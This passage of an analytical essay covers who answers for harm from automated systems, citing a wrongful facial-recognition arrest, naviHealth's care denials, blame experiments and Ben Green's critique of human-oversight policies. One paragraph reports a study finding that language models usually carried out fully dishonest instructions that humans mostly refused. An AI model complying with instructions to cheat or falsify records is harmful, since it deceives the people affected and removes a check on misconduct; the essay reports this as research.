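A responsibility gap is the least convincing diagnosis of Robert Dillon's arrest, because anyone who uses facial recognition can foresee that it will sometimes pick an innocent person. If there were a gap, the natural remedies would be a ban or automatic compensation for wrongful arrests. If the problem is many hands, each agency should have to record what it passed on, so that the sergeant answers for the missing candidate list and the detective for what the warrant application left out. If the detective is a crumple zone, the city should focus on its own policy and training, because disciplining him would change neither. If the allegations are true, he doesn't fit that role well, so requiring records would do more good here, though the policy also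 needs work.

naviHealth's denials call for different priorities. A mistaken forecast for one patient may be nobody's fault, and the remedy for that would be to keep paying for care until someone has examined the patient. Records of what each physician read would help with many hands, especially where physicians overruled case managers. But naviHealth's managers set the target that penalised staff for departing from the forecast. A court that looked only at case managers and physicians would miss the people who had the most control over that pressure. The best remedy is to drop the target and question the executives who approved it. In Frances Walter's earlier case, the medical director's own decision matters more.

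### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people assign some responsibility to machines. For *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy asked 940 participants about drivers who used either an AI assistant or a simple navigation instrument. Participants held the AI assistant, but not the simple instrument, partly responsible for what the driver did, even though they insisted that the AI was just a tool. They also gave the AI more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones.

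In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues found a pattern closer to Elish's. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Most relay failures involve errors by both, since the system gives bad advice and a person fails to catch it.

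People can also be blamed more for a mistake when they disagreed with the machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants found the radiologist liable when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had missed the bleed too, and 73% when the AI had detected it.

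The AI's agreement therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection, while overriding a correct warning led participants to hold the radiologist more responsible. This is the kind of personal penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The participants read short descriptions and didn't deliberate, so real juries might be more lenient or more severe. Holding a radiologist more responsible for ignoring a correct warning is partly reasonable, because the warning was evidence. But jurors see only the warnings that turned out to be right, and a radiologist also has to deal with false alarms.

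### Whether people feel less responsible

The evidence is mixed on whether people feel less responsible when a machine takes part. The students in Skitka's flight simulator who said they had offloaded responsibility made more errors. But in Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), pairs made up of either two humans or a human and a machine jointly chose how much money to give to others. Working with a machine instead of a human made no significant difference to how responsible or guilty people felt, or to how selfishly they chose. People may offload responsibility for a monitoring job more readily than for an openly selfish choice.

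People may also have a practical reason to use a machine, whether or not they feel less responsible. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to another person.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., Nature, 2025) is the largest investigation of delegation, with 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

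Other participants had to let a machine report their rolls. When they gave it explicit rules, such as what to report for each roll, about 75% stayed honest. When they only set a goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, just 12% to 16% did. When they chose examples for the machine to learn from, the share of honest people was in between. Letting people do the task themselves if they wanted didn't remove the effect.

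A machine's involvement therefore mattered less than how participants instructed it. Someone who sets a dial to "profit" never has to write down a lie. Some participants may also have assumed they were allowed to use the profit setting because the experimenters offered it, so the result doesn't prove that they felt less guilty. It still suggests making people state what they want a system to do in particular cases, as a precaution. The same precaution might help when the instructions go to employees, since naviHealth's managers could set a 1% target without naming any patient who should leave early.

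Köbis and colleagues also found that people given written instructions carried out fully dishonest ones less than half of the time, while language models usually complied. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating made the models comply less, but usually didn't stop them altogether. A manager who wants a file falsified may therefore be less likely to meet refusal from a software agent than from a clerk.

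### Whether human oversight shifts the blame

Many governments respond to these problems by requiring a person to review a system's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Yet the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, and when the algorithm fails, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

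Green proposes to put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify that choice and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public would be able to review the proposal. For the bridge department, that could mean publishing how many planted errors its managers caught.

One reply to Green is that oversight can work better than he suggests. The Straits Times column cites airline pilots, who learn how automation fails and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. Payment and feedback also helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but people still accepted most of the chatbot's faulty answers. That result supports Green's demand for evidence before an agency relies on its reviewers.

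A second reply is that naming a reviewer doesn't have to excuse anyone else. In *Lacey*, the special master made both law firms pay and did not penalise the individual lawyers. Whether oversight shifts blame to front-line staff depends on what courts and employers do after a failure. A law could state that an employee's approval is no defence for the agency.

The strongest objection to Green's test is that it could delay useful systems. Officials working without an algorithm also make mistakes, and nobody requires an agency to prove that its unaided staff are good enough. If a flawed program would help inspectors find more of the dangerous bridges, people could die while the agency waits for proof. An agency could meet this objection by testing staff with and without the program on the same past cases. This would show whether staff make better decisions with the program and which errors they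 fail to catch.
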